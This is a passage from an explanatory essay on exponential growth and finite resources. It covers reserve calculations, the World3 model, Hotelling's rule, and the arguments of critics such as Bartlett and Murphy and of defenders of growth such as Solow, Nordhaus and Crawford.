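| Copper | 4.6% | 36 | 21 | 48 |
| Chromium | 2.6% | 420 | 95 | 154 |
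| Coal | 4.1% | 2,300 | 111 | 150 |

Five times the reserves would make gold last more than three times as long, but coal only about a third longer. When the known gold ran out after nine years, yearly use would be only about 45% above its starting level, so four more stocks of the same size would last another 20 years. After 95 years, chromium use would be 12 times the present level, or about 22 million tonnes a year, so another four stocks the size of the first would last only 59 years. Doubling a stock extends its life by less than the time use takes to double, however large the stock was to begin with. For chromium, it adds 25 years.

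The growth rate matters more. Halving it to 1.3% would make the chromium last 143 years, which is a gain of 48 years.

The shape of the curve matters even more. If chromium use grew additively, by 2.6% of the 1970 level every year, the reserves would last 145 years, and five times the reserves would last 365. The claim that larger reserves barely help therefore depends on exponential growth. A critic who relies on it needs a good reason to expect the growth rate to stay the same.

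*The Limits to Growth* describes a computer model of a chromium-like mineral that includes ore quality, mining costs, better technology and substitutes. In that model, use rises, peaks and falls, and after 125 years the remaining 5% is too expensive to mine. The book did not predict that chromium use would rise until the last tonne was gone. Even with prices included, doubling the reserves in the model extends the period only from 125 to 145 years.

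The book applied the same reasoning to farmland, which people don't use up. It assumed that at most 3.2 billion hectares could be farmed and that each person needed 0.4 hectares for food. It projected a desperate shortage before 2000 if population growth and land needs per person stayed the same. Each doubling of yields would postpone the shortage by about 30 years, a little less than the population's doubling time at that point.

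### Two feedback loops

The book does offer a mechanism for exponential growth. According to its opening chapter, *The Nature of Exponential Growth*, any exponentially growing quantity is somehow involved in a positive feedback loop, where an increase in something causes it to increase further. Interest on a bank deposit is the simplest example. The book identifies two such loops in the world economy. People have children who grow up and have children of their own, and factories produce machines that go into more factories.

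The second loop is easy to write as an equation. Let K be the stock of industrial capital, v the capital needed for each unit of yearly output, i the share of output invested, and δ the share of capital that wears out each year. Output is K/v, so

dK/dt = (i/v − δ)K

If v is 3, i is 24% and δ is 5%, capital grows by 3% a year. The growth is exponential because a larger capital stock produces proportionally more new capital.

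But growth stays exponential only if the term in brackets stays constant. If v rises to 4, perhaps because miners need more machinery to reach poorer ores, growth falls to 1% a year. If v reaches 4.8, growth stops, although factories are still producing new machines. So a feedback loop is necessary for exponential growth in people or capital, but not sufficient.

In the book's own account, falling death rates had sped up population growth, which shows that such conditions change. The book also predicts that people will want fewer children as they grow richer, after a delay of a generation or two. For industry, it gives average growth of 7% a year between 1963 and 1968, a short period from which to infer a constant rate.

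The growth rates in the mineral table don't come from the loops, either. They come from the US Bureau of Mines, which gave high, average and low projections for each mineral. The average was 6.4% a year for aluminium and 1.1% for tin, whose low projection was zero. The coal projections assumed that industry would start turning coal into gas and liquid fuel. The book attributes rising mineral use to the two loops, but it doesn't explain how the Bureau arrived at its rates. More people and more factories are a good reason to expect chromium use to rise, but they don't justify assuming that it will rise by 2.6% every year for a century.

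### World3

World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, connects the two loops to limits on resources, land and pollution. Its five main parts cover population, farming, industry, non-renewable resources and pollution, and it treats the whole world as one region. Brian Hayes translated the program line by line into JavaScript for his American Scientist article *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012) and counted about 150 equations. Of these, 12 track stocks such as people and capital, 21 set the flows into and out of those stocks, and the rest determine how one part of the model affects another. At each step the computer adds the inflow to each stock, subtracts the outflow, and uses the new levels to calculate the next flows. The stock of non-renewable resources has no inflow, so it can only shrink.

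World3 multiplies population by use per head, rather than assuming that mineral use grows by a constant percentage. Use per head rises steeply as industrial output per head increases, then levels off. The modellers based this curve on steel and copper use in the United States, where use per head had flattened as people grew richer and spent more of their income on services. World3's assumptions about demand are therefore more cautious than those in the book's mineral table.

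Depletion affects industry mainly by making extraction more expensive. As the stock shrinks, industry needs more capital to obtain the same amount of material and has less left to invest. This acts like a rise in v in the capital equation above.

The standard run starts in 1900 and assumes no great change in human values or in how the system works. In 1970 the world still has about 95% of its 1900 resources, enough for 250 years at that year's rate of use. As population and industry keep growing, the stock falls quickly. Eventually investment can no longer replace the capital that wears out, and industry collapses. Farming and services collapse too, because they depend on industry for fertilizer, equipment and energy. Population keeps rising for a while, because it responds slowly, and then falls as food and health care run short.

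If the model starts with twice the resources, industry grows for a few years longer, until pollution reduces food production and raises the death rate. Stopping population growth in 1975 doesn't prevent a collapse, because capital keeps growing and uses up the resources. The model avoids overshoot and collapse only when population stops growing in 1975 and capital stops growing in 1985. Defenders of growth have since rerun the model with technology that keeps improving.

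Hayes's article in American Scientist reports a common complaint that nobody needs such an elaborate model to show that exponential growth cannot last forever. A rough check supports the complaint. If use grows 4% a year, the formula for the exponential reserve index gives 60 years for a supply that would last 250 years at constant use, so it would run out around 2030. World3's resources run out by the middle of the century. If the supply is doubled, the formula gives 76 years.

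But the formula cannot show whether growth would level off smoothly near a limit or overshoot and collapse, which was the modellers' main interest. World3 overshoots because its parts respond late. Children take years to become parents, and pollution takes years to do harm. The modellers said that changing the model's numbers would shift the date of a collapse but generally not the pattern. That is plausible for small changes, but the model contains more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values. According to Hayes, many were very uncertain, and nobody had analysed the errors statistically.

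### "Not a model"

The physicist Albert Bartlett made the critics' case without a computer model. In his 1978 paper on the energy crisis, he preferred "the pristine simplicity of elementary mathematics" to statistics. He derived the same equation as the 1972 book and called its result the exponential expiration time. The paper repeats his earlier description of the equation as "the best-kept scientific secret of the century". But the 1972 book had already printed the equation in the notes to its mineral table, and R. T. Robiscoe had published it again in 1973. Bartlett later apologized for having missed Robiscoe's paper.

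Before that, Bartlett had applied the formula to American coal in a letter to *Physics Today*. He calculated that the coal would last 2,980 years at the current rate of use, but only 100 years if use grew by 5% a year. Winicur, in *More on coal reserves*, a reply from May 1977, objected that use would start to fall before the coal ran out, either because people chose to use less or because what was left became hard to mine. He also questioned whether growth before the decline would be exponential. The table gives some of his results for a decline that starts halfway through the coal's life.

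| Starting growth rate | Exponential growth until the coal runs out | Exponential growth, then a straight-line decline | Additive growth, then a straight-line decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 years | 157 years | 459 years |
| 3% | 149 years | 233 years | 582 years |
| 2% | 205 years | 316 years | 701 years |

A decline makes the coal last a little over 50% longer in these cases. Replacing exponential growth with additive growth more than doubles its life again. Winicur accepted that the reserves were finite, but thought additive growth might leave enough time to find other sources of energy.

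In a reply printed below the letter, Bartlett said he had offered "not a model" but "the simplest possible calculation" of what continued growth would do. He agreed that coal use would not grow exponentially until the coal ran out, and recommended the geologist M. King Hubbert's curves, in which production rises and then falls. He defended exponential growth against the additive alternative only by saying that the economy was "totally committed" to steady growth in energy use.

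Bartlett aimed his calculation at people who wanted coal production to grow fast and also promised that the coal would last for centuries. One official had said it would last between 300 and 1,000 years, and a publication had called for a "staggering growth rate". Bartlett showed that such fast growth was incompatible with such a long supply. He did not need to explain why production would grow, because the people he was criticizing had already proposed that growth.

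World oil use grew by about 7% a year until the 1970s. Donella Meadows (1989), who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, wrote that if the whole Earth were made of oil, growth at that rate would use it up in 342 years. A coal supply that would last 1,000 years at a constant rate of use would last only 61 years. She added that oil use had not kept growing at 7% and could not have done so. But its growth had slowed while oil was still plentiful.

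In *Reflections on Sustainability, Population Growth, and the Environment*, Bartlett (1994) makes the broader claim that "sustainable growth" of material things is an oxymoron, because growth by a fixed percentage soon leads to enormous numbers. At 7% a year, a town of 10,000 people would have about ten million a century later. His conclusion is sound if "sustainable" means lasting indefinitely, but it doesn't depend on the percentage being fixed, because growth by a constant amount each year would also eventually pass any finite limit.

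### Murphy's boiling Earth

In *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), a post on his blog Do the Math, the physicist Tom Murphy applied Bartlett's method to all forms of energy. He started from US energy use, which he reported had grown by about 2.9% a year since 1650. For the calculation he used 2.3%, which makes energy use grow tenfold every century.

Murphy's 2022 Nature Physics article *Limits to economic growth* starts with present world energy use of 18 terawatts (trillion watts). At 2.3% growth a year, this reaches about 100 terawatts in 2100 and 1,000 in 2200. In roughly 400 years, people would use as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. In 1,300 years they would use the Sun's entire output, and 1,100 years after that, the output of every star in the galaxy. The last step is impossible even in principle, since light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

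The strongest part of his argument concerns heat. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth must radiate into space. A warmer planet radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. With Murphy's figures, the balance is

4σ(T − 33)⁴ = 961 + 0.11 × 10^(t/100)

Here T is the surface temperature in kelvin, t is the number of years after 2000, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The left side is the heat the Earth radiates. On the right, 961 is the sunlight it absorbs and the second term is the heat from human energy use, both in watts per square metre of the disc the Earth presents to the Sun. The 33 is a rough allowance for the greenhouse effect. In 2000 the human term is negligible and T is 288 kelvin, or about 15°C. After about 427 years T reaches 373 kelvin, the boiling point of water.

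The source of the energy makes little difference to this result. Mineral reserves can grow when people find new deposits or better methods of extraction, but no invention lets the Earth get rid of extra heat without warming up.

Murphy calls the extrapolation an illustration of "absurdity", not a prediction. He chose 2.3% for convenience rather than fitting it to the data. He also notes that growth in energy use has slowed over the past 50 years and that most of the earlier growth came from fossil fuels, which people can burn only once. He argues by contradiction. He assumes that energy use keeps growing by 2.3% a year, shows that the oceans would boil, and concludes that the assumption is false.

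The proof works, but boiling is as near as four centuries away only if growth is exponential. Boiling requires energy use to grow about 19,000-fold. If energy use instead rose by a fixed amount each year, equal to 2.3% of its level in 2000, that would take more than 800,000 years.

Murphy then asks whether the economy could keep growing with constant energy use. Suppose half of economic activity depends on physical resources and stops growing, while the whole economy still grows tenfold every century. The physical share would shrink to 5% of the total after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Murphy finds this ludicrous, because food, energy and materials would become almost free even though nobody could live without them.

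This step is weaker than the one about heat. A smaller share of income doesn't mean a lower price. If people earned ten times as much and food cost the same, the share of income they spent on food would fall to a tenth of what it was, but farmers would be no worse off. Murphy's limit comes from an assumption about what people will pay for, which doesn't follow from physics.

### Garrett's attempt to derive growth from physics

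The atmospheric scientist Timothy Garrett has tried to give a physical explanation for exponential growth. On his blog, Nephologue, he complains that economists often present it as "a God-given truth" without asking where it comes from. He argues that a system uses resources to grow, and that growth brings it into contact with more resources. A fishing fleet sells its catch, buys more boats and catches more fish. In the same way, civilization uses energy to build the things that give it access to more energy.

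*Can we predict long-run economic growth?* (2012) puts this into three equations:

dC/dt = Y

a = λC

Y = ηC

Y is the world's yearly economic output, adjusted for inflation. C is wealth, which Garrett defines as the sum of all output in history. Civilization uses energy at the rate a, and λ is a constant. Together the equations imply that wealth and energy use both grow at the rate η, which *Thermodynamics of long-run economic innovation and growth* (2013) puts at about 2.2% a year.

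The first equation follows from his definition of wealth, and the third defines η as current output divided by all past output, so only the second could be wrong. It ties energy use to everything people have ever produced, on the grounds that the roads, buildings and networks built in the past still need energy. *Long-run evolution of the global economy* (2016) argues that maintaining them generally takes much more energy than new growth does. If so, energy use would keep rising even if economic growth stopped. As long as the world produced the same amount each year, C would rise by that amount, and energy use would grow linearly.

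The equations predict that energy use will grow at the rate η. *Past production constrains current energy demands* (2020) gives recent growth in energy use as about 2% a year, close to the 2.2% in the earlier paper. This gives Garrett's model some support, but agreement over a short period cannot show that λ has stayed constant throughout history.

Even if the second equation is right, it doesn't make growth exponential, because η can change. Any growth fits the third equation if η is free to vary, and Garrett expects it to vary. On Nephologue he explains that boats in a growing fleet compete for the same fish, so the fleet's access to fish grows more slowly than the fleet. The same happens to a sphere that grows in proportion to the material it takes in through its surface. The surface increases only as the two-thirds power of the volume, so the volume eventually rises with the cube of time,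 more slowly than any exponential. Decay and resource depletion also slow growth, while new discoveries can speed it up again.

Garrett's 2013 paper overstates one consequence of the model. Its results include the claim that a growing world economy requires energy use to grow "super-exponentially, or at an accelerating rate", but the equations support only "at an accelerating rate". Output grows if energy use rises by more each year than the year before, which happens in ordinary exponential growth and in many slower kinds of growth.

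### What follows if growth continues

Many of these arguments are about what would happen if growth continued. *Notes on "The Limits to Growth" and surrounding material*, an essay on a discussion forum, reads the 1972 book this way. It treats the scenarios as thought experiments and takes the core claim to be that continued exponential growth in resource use would probably lead to collapse by 2100. Hayes, in American Scientist, replies in effect that the book is full of blunt statements about the future. The book supports both readings. It says that its extrapolations of national income are not predictions and that the exact timing in World3 means little, but it also says that, without a major change in the system, growth in population and industry "will certainly stop within the next century".

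Critics who argue from what would happen if growth continued don't need to give a mechanism for that growth when their opponents already predict it. Bartlett's reply to the coal enthusiasts succeeds for this reason, as does Murphy's reply to anyone who expects energy use to grow by 2.3% a year indefinitely. Critics also don't need a growth mechanism to show that the use of a finite stock must end, because even constant use would exhaust the chromium reserves in 420 years.

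The critics' case that the end is near depends on exponential growth continuing. At 2.6% growth, half the chromium reserves would be used in the last 23 or 24 of the 95 years, so the result depends heavily on what happens more than 70 years after the data end. If growth slowed before then, the reserves could last far longer.

*The Limits to Growth* replied that anyone who rejects an extrapolation must say which causes of growth will change, by how much and when. That is reasonable, but someone who uses the extrapolation as a forecast must also explain why those causes will stay the same.

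The conditional argument also doesn't show that the end of growth would be a disaster. Growth in chromium use could stop because the metal became too expensive, or because people already had all the steel they wanted. World3 was an attempt to find out whether growth would end gently or violently, and its result depends on the strength of many uncertain relationships.

The difference matters most when critics recommend action. Jay Forrester, the engineer who developed the method behind World3, told a congressional committee in the 1970s that slowing investment in industry and food production would help slow population growth. To justify such a costly policy, he needed to show not only that exponential growth would eventually be impossible, but also that growth would otherwise continue until it did serious harm.

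## Defenders of growth: rising prices and compounding technology

The critics' reserve calculations assume that people use more of a mineral every year until none is left. Defenders of growth object that a scarce mineral becomes expensive, so buyers cut back long before it runs out. They add that technology keeps improving, so a calculation in which demand compounds should have technology compound too. Each objection contains its own exponential, which needs a mechanism as much as the critics' exponential did.

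### Hotelling's rule

The argument about prices goes back to *The Economics of Exhaustible Resources*, a 1931 article by the American economist Harold Hotelling. Someone who owns a tonne of ore in the ground can sell it now or wait a year. If the owner sells now, the ore brings in today's net price, p₀, which is the market price minus the cost of extraction. Banked at an annual interest rate r, that money grows to p₀(1 + r) in a year. If the owner waits, the ore brings in next year's net price, p₁.

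When p₁ is the smaller amount, every owner wants to sell now. The extra ore lowers today's price and leaves less for next year, which raises next year's price. When p₁ is larger, owners hold back and the opposite happens. Prices settle only when both choices pay the same:

p₁ = (1 + r)p₀

The same reasoning applies every year, so the net price rises exponentially at the rate of interest.

This exponential growth is derived from compound interest. Owners have reason to leave ore in the ground only if they expect its value to grow at least as fast as money in the bank, which compounds. A forecaster can check the conditions for the derivation. Owners must compete with one another, know roughly how much ore exists, expect to keep what they own and foresee later prices. The interest rate must also stay constant. If it changes, the net price still grows at the current interest rate, but its path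 is no longer exponential.

A simple demand curve shows how this affects use. Suppose buyers want 100 − p thousand tonnes a year at a price of p dollars a tonne, so at $100 they want none, having switched to a substitute. Extraction costs nothing, interest is 4% (compounded continuously), and the stock is 2.84 million tonnes. The price must start at about $13.50 to reach $100 just as owners sell the last tonne.

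| Year | Price per tonne | Use per year (thousand tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $13.50 | 86.5 |
| 10 | $20.20 | 79.8 |
| 25 | $36.80 | 63.2 |
| 40 | $67.00 | 33.0 |
| 50 | $100.00 | 0 |

At the first year's rate of use, this stock would last 33 years. If use grew by 2.6% a year, it would last 24 years. If prices followed Hotelling's rule, it would last 50 years, and use would fall every year.

The example assumes a fixed demand curve, however, while the critics were worried about growing demand. Suppose buyers want g percent more each year at any given price, and each 1% rise in price cuts use by ε percent. Use then grows at roughly g − εr percent a year, where r is the interest rate. If demand for chromium grew by 2.6% a year at constant prices and the interest rate were 4%, use would fall only if ε were above 0.65.

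Even that assumes buyers pay only the net price. If extraction costs make up nine-tenths of the market price, a 4% rise in the net price adds only 0.4% to the market price, and ε would have to exceed 6.5. The price signal gets stronger as the net price becomes a larger share of the market price, but use could grow for decades first.

### Whether prices have followed the rule

Testing the rule is hard because it depends on the cost of extracting the next tonne, which usually isn't public. One way around this is to use the value of mining companies. If the net price rises at the rate of interest, a tonne in the ground is worth today's net price no matter when its owner plans to sell it. In 1985 Merton Miller and Charles Upton found that the stock-market values of American oil and gas companies roughly fitted this prediction. In 1991 Robert Halvorsen and Tim Smith tested the theory on data from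 Canadian metal mining and strongly rejected it.

Long price records don't follow the rule closely either. In *Lethal Model 2*, Nordhaus (1992) divided American resource prices by manufacturing wages. Measured this way, the prices of oil and coal fell by a factor of 5 to 6.5 from 1880 to 1970, and copper, iron ore, lead and zinc became cheaper by 1.6% to 2.4% a year over about a century. The exception was standing timber, whose price rose by 1.5% a year from 1910 to 1986. Most of the declines stopped around 1970.

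Dividing by wages makes the fall steeper than dividing by other goods' prices would, because wages rose faster. Even so, none of these minerals became steadily more expensive at anything close to the rate of interest.

Falling market prices can be consistent with Hotelling's rule if extraction is becoming cheaper. Suppose a mineral costs $100 a tonne, of which $90 is extraction cost falling by 2% a year and $10 is net price rising by 4%. The market price falls to about $82 after 25 years, then climbs back to $100 by year 47. In a comment printed with Nordhaus's paper, the economist Robert Stavins notes that Robert Pindyck had predicted such a U-shaped path in theory and that Margaret Slade had found it for many resources.

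That reconciles the rule with the price record but makes the rule less useful. Prices could fall for decades whether or not a mineral was becoming scarcer, so low prices in 1972 were weaker evidence of abundance than the defenders supposed.

Short-run prices also swung far too much for mining companies to detect a trend of a few per cent a year. According to The New York Review of Books, copper cost about $2,000 a ton in December 1973, more than $3,000 the following April, and about $1,500 by December 1974. These swings were partly due to speculation by investors.

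Hotelling's rule is therefore a well-derived exponential whose conditions often fail. It supports the defenders' important point that scarcity gives owners a reason to hold back some of a resource and buyers a reason to economize. But higher prices do not create more ore, and Nordhaus accepts that they can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it. To show that growth can continue, the defenders must also rely on technology.

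### Letting technology compound

In a New York Times review of *The Limits to Growth*, Passell, Roberts and Ross (1972) accused the modellers of fixing the result. Population and industry could grow exponentially in the model, but technology could not. In the runs with better technology, it could at most double resources and crop yields and cut pollution from each source by three-quarters, and exponential demand will always outgrow limits of that kind.

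The book's chromium example, in which use grows by 2.6% a year, shows how much this matters. If a one-time improvement in technology halves the chromium needed per unit of output, the reserves last 120 years instead of 95. Suppose instead that the chromium needed per unit falls by a constant percentage every year, while output grows fast enough that use would rise by 2.6% a year without the improvement.

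| Yearly fall in chromium per unit of output | Resulting growth in use | Life of the reserves |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6% | 95 years |
| 1% | 1.6% | 128 years |
| 2% | 0.6% | 210 years |
| 2.6% | 0% | 420 years |
| 3% | −0.4% | unlimited |

In the last row, all future use totals 250 times the present year's, so 40% of the chromium is never mined. The reserves never run out if the yearly improvement exceeds about 2.84%. Whether the world runs out of chromium therefore depends on which of two assumed percentages is larger.

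Some critics made this kind of change to the computer models themselves. In a note in *Science* in August 1972, Robert Boyd added technology as a variable to World2, Forrester's forerunner of World3, along with other assumptions that a technological optimist would make, and the model no longer collapsed. A group at the University of Sussex gave World3 technical progress that continued every year and found that enough of it postponed the collapse indefinitely. They published the results in *Models of Doom* (1973), which American Scientist calls the most carefully argued rebuttal of the 1972 book.

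In *Limits to Growth Revisited*, a survey of the debate, Hecox (1976) reports that several critics reached very different conclusions by substituting assumptions they thought equally plausible. This weakened the modellers' case, because they had presented overshoot and collapse as the outcome under every assumption they tested. But a rerun that avoids collapse by adding steady technical progress is no better as a forecast, because its result follows from that assumption as directly as collapse followed from the original ones.

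The defenders gave little support for assuming that technology grows exponentially. Passell and colleagues wrote that the best statistical estimates suggest it does, but named no estimate and offered no mechanism. They challenged the modellers to produce evidence to the contrary. They also expected people to tap controlled nuclear fusion, a virtually unlimited source of energy, within 50 years, but by 2022 no fusion plant was supplying electricity.

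The defenders of growth had a stronger argument about prices, though they overstated it. They complained that World3 had no prices to make people conserve, substitute and explore. World3 and the book's separate chromium model do allow for rising extraction costs, but neither includes a continuing stream of inventions prompted by high prices.

### Solow's productivity of resources

Robert Solow, who had already complained about conclusions built into such models, offered some evidence in a 1973 essay. *Denial, Then and Now* (2015), a hostile blog post, quotes the core of his argument. Economists routinely divide output by the number of workers to get labour productivity. Solow argued that they could equally divide national output by the coal or vanadium used to get the productivity of those resources. Labour productivity had risen for a long time, and he suggested that resource productivity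 could too. After looking at several minerals, he saw no reason not to think of it as rising "more or less exponentially".

Oil was an exception in his own figures. The United States produced about as much output per barrel in 1970 as in 1951.

Solow's argument successfully answers the claim that collapse was inevitable, because he only had to show that continued improvement was possible, and it had already been happening for several materials. But his reason to expect improvement at a constant rate is only an exponential curve fitted to past data. Output per unit of a mineral rises whenever output grows faster than use of the mineral. This can happen because engineers learn to use less of it, manufacturers switch to another material, or people spend more on services. The last two don't have to continue at the same rate.

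The choice of curve also matters here. Suppose national output grows by 2% a year. If output per tonne of a mineral also grows exponentially at 2%, use of the mineral stays constant. If output per tonne instead grows by a fixed amount each year, equal to 2% of its initial level, use is only 6% higher after 19 years, the length of Solow's oil record, but nearly two and a half times as high after a century.

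*Denial, Then and Now* raises a further problem from Jevons, who argued that using coal more economically did not reduce the amount burned, because it made coal-powered goods cheaper and people bought more of them. In the chromium table, a faster fall in chromium per unit of output would then also increase the growth of output, cancelling some of the saving. Jevons's argument doesn't show that the whole saving must disappear, but it does mean that the two percentages are not independent.

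Other contemporaries saw that the optimists were extrapolating too. In 1974 the British economist Wilfred Beckerman argued that mineral supplies had always matched demand, and that a prediction based on this record would have to show them continuing to do so. The New York Review of Books replied in 1975 that painless adjustment in the past did not guarantee the same in the future, just as past growth of 2.6% a year in chromium use did not guarantee the same growth later. *Limits to the growth debate*, an article in Resources, attacked the 1972 book's data and methods, but also questioned the futurist Herman Kahn's "almost undiluted technological optimism".

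Hecox also pointed out that critics who trusted human adaptability had not explained why people would recognize problems in time to prevent them. In World3, society collapses partly because people recognize problems too late.

### Nordhaus's race between technology and scarcity

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, had written one of the harshest early critiques of these models. He returned to the subject in 1992, when the authors of *The Limits to Growth* published a sequel, *Beyond the Limits*. His paper replaces the world model's 150 or so equations with a single one:

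Y = H·L^0.6·R^0.1·T^0.1·K^0.2

Y is output, L labour, R the flow of natural resources, T land and K capital. H is the level of technology, and its growth rate, h, is the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that doesn't come from growth in measured inputs. Each exponent gives the percentage by which output rises when its input rises by 1%.

Nordhaus then makes four assumptions. Land is fixed, capital grows as fast as output, population and labour grow at a rate n, and people use up a constant fraction μ of the remaining resources each year, so that resource use shrinks at the rate μ. Adding up the contributions gives the growth rate of output per person:

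(h − 0.2n − 0.1μ)/0.8

Without technical progress, the last two terms drag living standards down indefinitely, as the critics predict. With n at 1% and μ at 0.5%, the drag inside the brackets is 0.25% a year, so technology must improve faster than that for living standards to rise. According to Nordhaus, technology in developed countries had improved by 1% to 2% a year. At those rates, output per person grows by 0.9% to 2.2% a year.

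In this model, society decays to extinction if h stays slightly below 0.25%, and living standards rise without limit if h stays slightly above it. Nordhaus uses this to show how fragile the critics' forecast is, but the optimistic forecast depends on the same threshold. If h stays constant at its recorded 1% to 2%, it will remain well above that threshold.

If technology grew additively, improving by 1.5% in the first year and by the same absolute amount every year after that, its percentage growth rate would keep falling. After about 330 years it would drop below the 0.25% drag, and output per person would start to decline. If population stopped growing, the drag would be only 0.05%, and the decline would not start for more than 1,900 years. So the defenders need exponential technology to show that growth can last forever, but additive improvement is enough to show that it can last for centuries.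 The bigger assumption over such a period may be that the exponents in the production function stay the same.

Nordhaus also estimated the drag directly for 1980 to 2050. For energy, he compared a model of actual fuel supplies with one in which fuel was unlimited at current prices. For other minerals, he extended a detailed study of copper. The other estimates are rougher.

| Source of drag | Lost growth (percentage points a year) |
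|---|---|
| Energy fuels | 0.155 |
| Land | 0.052 |
| Local pollution | 0.044 |
| Other minerals | 0.029 |
| Climate change | 0.029 |
| Total | 0.309 |

This would reduce growth in output per person from 1.6% a year to 1.29%. After 70 years, people would be about two and a half times as rich as at the start, instead of three times. Nordhaus calls his figures extremely tentative and lists problems they leave out, such as tropical deforestation and the loss of genetic diversity. But the drag would have to be about five times as large to stop growth in output per person.

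He put far more work into estimating the 0.31% than the 1.6%. He took the 1.6% from the models behind his estimates, and it matches the average for advanced economies since 1820. Such averages can hide large changes. By his own figures, output per hour in the American private economy grew by 2.9% a year from 1948 to 1973 but by only 0.9% from 1973 to 1989. He concludes that resource exhaustion explains only a small part of the slowdown. This means that technical progress can slow sharply for other reasons.

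The comments printed with the paper mostly support it. Stavins agrees that minerals and fuels are unlikely to run out suddenly, because they have owners and prices. He thinks overshoot and collapse are more likely for some living resources. A species that needs a minimum population to find mates and replace its losses will die out once hunting pushes it below that number, even if the hunting stops. The passenger pigeon disappeared even though hunters did not shoot every bird. Nobody owns a wild flock or a school of whales, so Hotelling's reason for waiting doesn't apply to them.

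Martin Weitzman, the other commentator, thought that Nordhaus had underestimated the cost of pollution. Nordhaus measured this cost by spending on pollution control, but when cleaning up is difficult, a sensible society will also accept slower growth. Weitzman calculated that the true drag could be two or three times the spending. Tripling the figure for local pollution would raise the total drag from about 0.31 to 0.40 percentage points, which would not change the conclusion.

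Weitzman also raised a broader and more serious doubt. Classical economists expected limited land to end growth, but their successors came to believe the opposite. He asked why economists, having reversed themselves so completely in a century, shouldn't do so again. His own best guess was close to Nordhaus's, but with a wider margin of error. Economists still disagree. *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, a recent essay, describes a Guardian article, signed by Thomas Piketty and Joseph Stiglitz among others, that called economic growth a "doomed strategy". It contrasts this with the view of Philippe Aghion and Simon Johnson, who blame Europe's relative decline on too little innovation.

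### Simon's ingenuity and Crawford's reinvestment

Nordhaus's equation takes technical progress as given. The American economist Julian Simon tried to explain where it comes from. In *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), he argued that a shortage raises prices, and high prices attract people who hope to profit by finding new supplies, substitutes or ways of using less. In his account, many fail but some succeed, and their solutions eventually leave people better off than if the shortage had never happened. Simon's ultimate resource was human ingenuity, so he thought a larger population would cause more problems at first but later produce more solutions.

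Simon's mechanism for continued improvement explains why people respond to scarcity and why known reserves are a poor guide to the distant future, but it doesn't imply any particular percentage rate of improvement. To keep prices from rising, technology would have to improve as fast as demand grew, and therefore exponentially whenever demand grew exponentially. The two sides disagree about whether the response to scarcity is always that strong. If people find the easiest substitutes first, each new shortage might take more effort to solve than the last, and progress would slow even as inventors kept working.

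Jason Crawford supplies the missing percentage in *Exponential growth is the baseline*, a post on The Roots of Progress. Suppose an economy devotes 10% of its resources to growth each year and gets back 1.3 units for every unit it invests. It spends 10 out of every 100 units and receives 13, so it grows by 3%. Next year it invests 10% of a larger total. If s is the share invested and q the return on each unit, then

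growth rate = s(q − 1)

As long as s and q stay constant, growth is exponential.

Of the defenders' arguments about technology, this is the only one that derives a constant percentage rate. It is also a version of the industrial feedback loop in *The Limits to Growth*. The two sides drew opposite conclusions because the critics expected the conditions the loop depends on to fail as resources ran down, while Crawford expects new technology to preserve them.

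The main difficulty is the assumption that the return stays constant. If q falls from 1.3 to 1.2, growth drops from 3% to 2% unless the economy raises the share it invests from 10% to 15%. To keep growing at 3%, it would have to invest 30% if q fell to 1.1 and 100% if q fell to 1.03, so a rising share can make up for a falling return only for a while.

Crawford accepts that new ideas are getting harder to find, and that the number of researchers needed to keep computer chips improving at their usual rate has risen 18-fold since 1971. He argues that a growing economy can pay for this, because a constant share of growing output provides a growing research budget. This works for money and equipment but less well for people, since a constant share of a population that has stopped growing provides no additional researchers. The Roots of Progress calls the slowdown in population "deeply worrying"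 for this reason, and mentions artificial intelligence as one possible solution. Formal models of knowledge growth address the same problem by specifying how strongly existing ideas help to produce new ones.

Crawford also argues from history. The number of transistors on a chip has grown exponentially for decades, and energy use per person did so for a couple of centuries, though he notes that it flattened around 1970. His examples show that exponential growth can last a long time, but not that we should expect it by default.

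He also concedes that economic growth cannot stay exponential forever, but he thinks the hard limits, such as the speed of light, are so distant that people can ignore them for almost all practical purposes. If a civilization could not travel faster than light, the volume of space it could reach would grow at most with the cube of time, which is slower than any exponential.

### Physical floors

Critics also argue that if output grows while resource use stays constant or falls, each unit of output must use less and less of the resource, and there may be a minimum it needs. A copper wire might be made thinner or replaced by glass fibre, but a person needs a certain amount of food energy however good the farming is.

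Nordhaus calls a resource "essential" if each unit of output requires some positive minimum amount of it that no quantity of other inputs can replace. If a finite resource is essential in this sense, and technology can't lower the minimum, output must eventually shrink as fast as the resource does. The exponents in Nordhaus's equation imply that the economy as a whole has no such minimum. If output grew by 2.29% a year, his estimate after subtracting the drag, while resource use fell by 0.5% a year, the resources used per unit of output would fall to about 6% of the present amount after a century and to 0.02% after three centuries. Nordhaus treats whether such minimums exist as a question for research.

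The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen argued that because all production turns useful energy into waste heat, the Earth's stock of useful energy would eventually run out even if population and consumption stayed constant. Nordhaus puts the resulting drag on growth at zero, because most of the useful energy in the ground is in fuels, which his energy estimate already includes, and the Sun keeps supplying more. Georgescu-Roegen himself wrote that the whole stock of natural resources was worth only a few days of sunlight. This is a good answer to the claim that the economy must run down, but a weaker one to the claim that output cannot grow forever, because sunlight arrives at a roughly constant rate.

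In a footnote, Nordhaus calculated that a flight from Washington to New Haven used about 240 million joules of fuel per passenger, although the theoretical minimum was only about 2,800 joules. That leaves room for an 86,000-fold improvement, but exponential efficiency gains would use up this finite margin just as exponential demand uses up a finite stock. If efficiency improved by 2% a year, it would reach the limit in under 600 years, and a gap ten times as wide would add only about 115 years.

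Pollution can impose a floor too. Nordhaus gives the example of a gas that nature removes slowly and that causes a catastrophe above some concentration. If the catastrophe came at double the natural concentration of carbon dioxide, then on 1992 figures the world could safely emit about 7.5 billion tons of carbon a year, a quarter more than it did then. If emissions per unit of output could not fall, output could never rise more than a quarter above its 1992 level. Nordhaus stresses that nobody had shown these assumptions to be realistic. If emissions per unit of output can fall to zero, as they do when solar power replaces coal, this limit disappears, though Murphy's limit on waste heat remains.

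## The view that growth levels off, and the S-shaped curves used to model it

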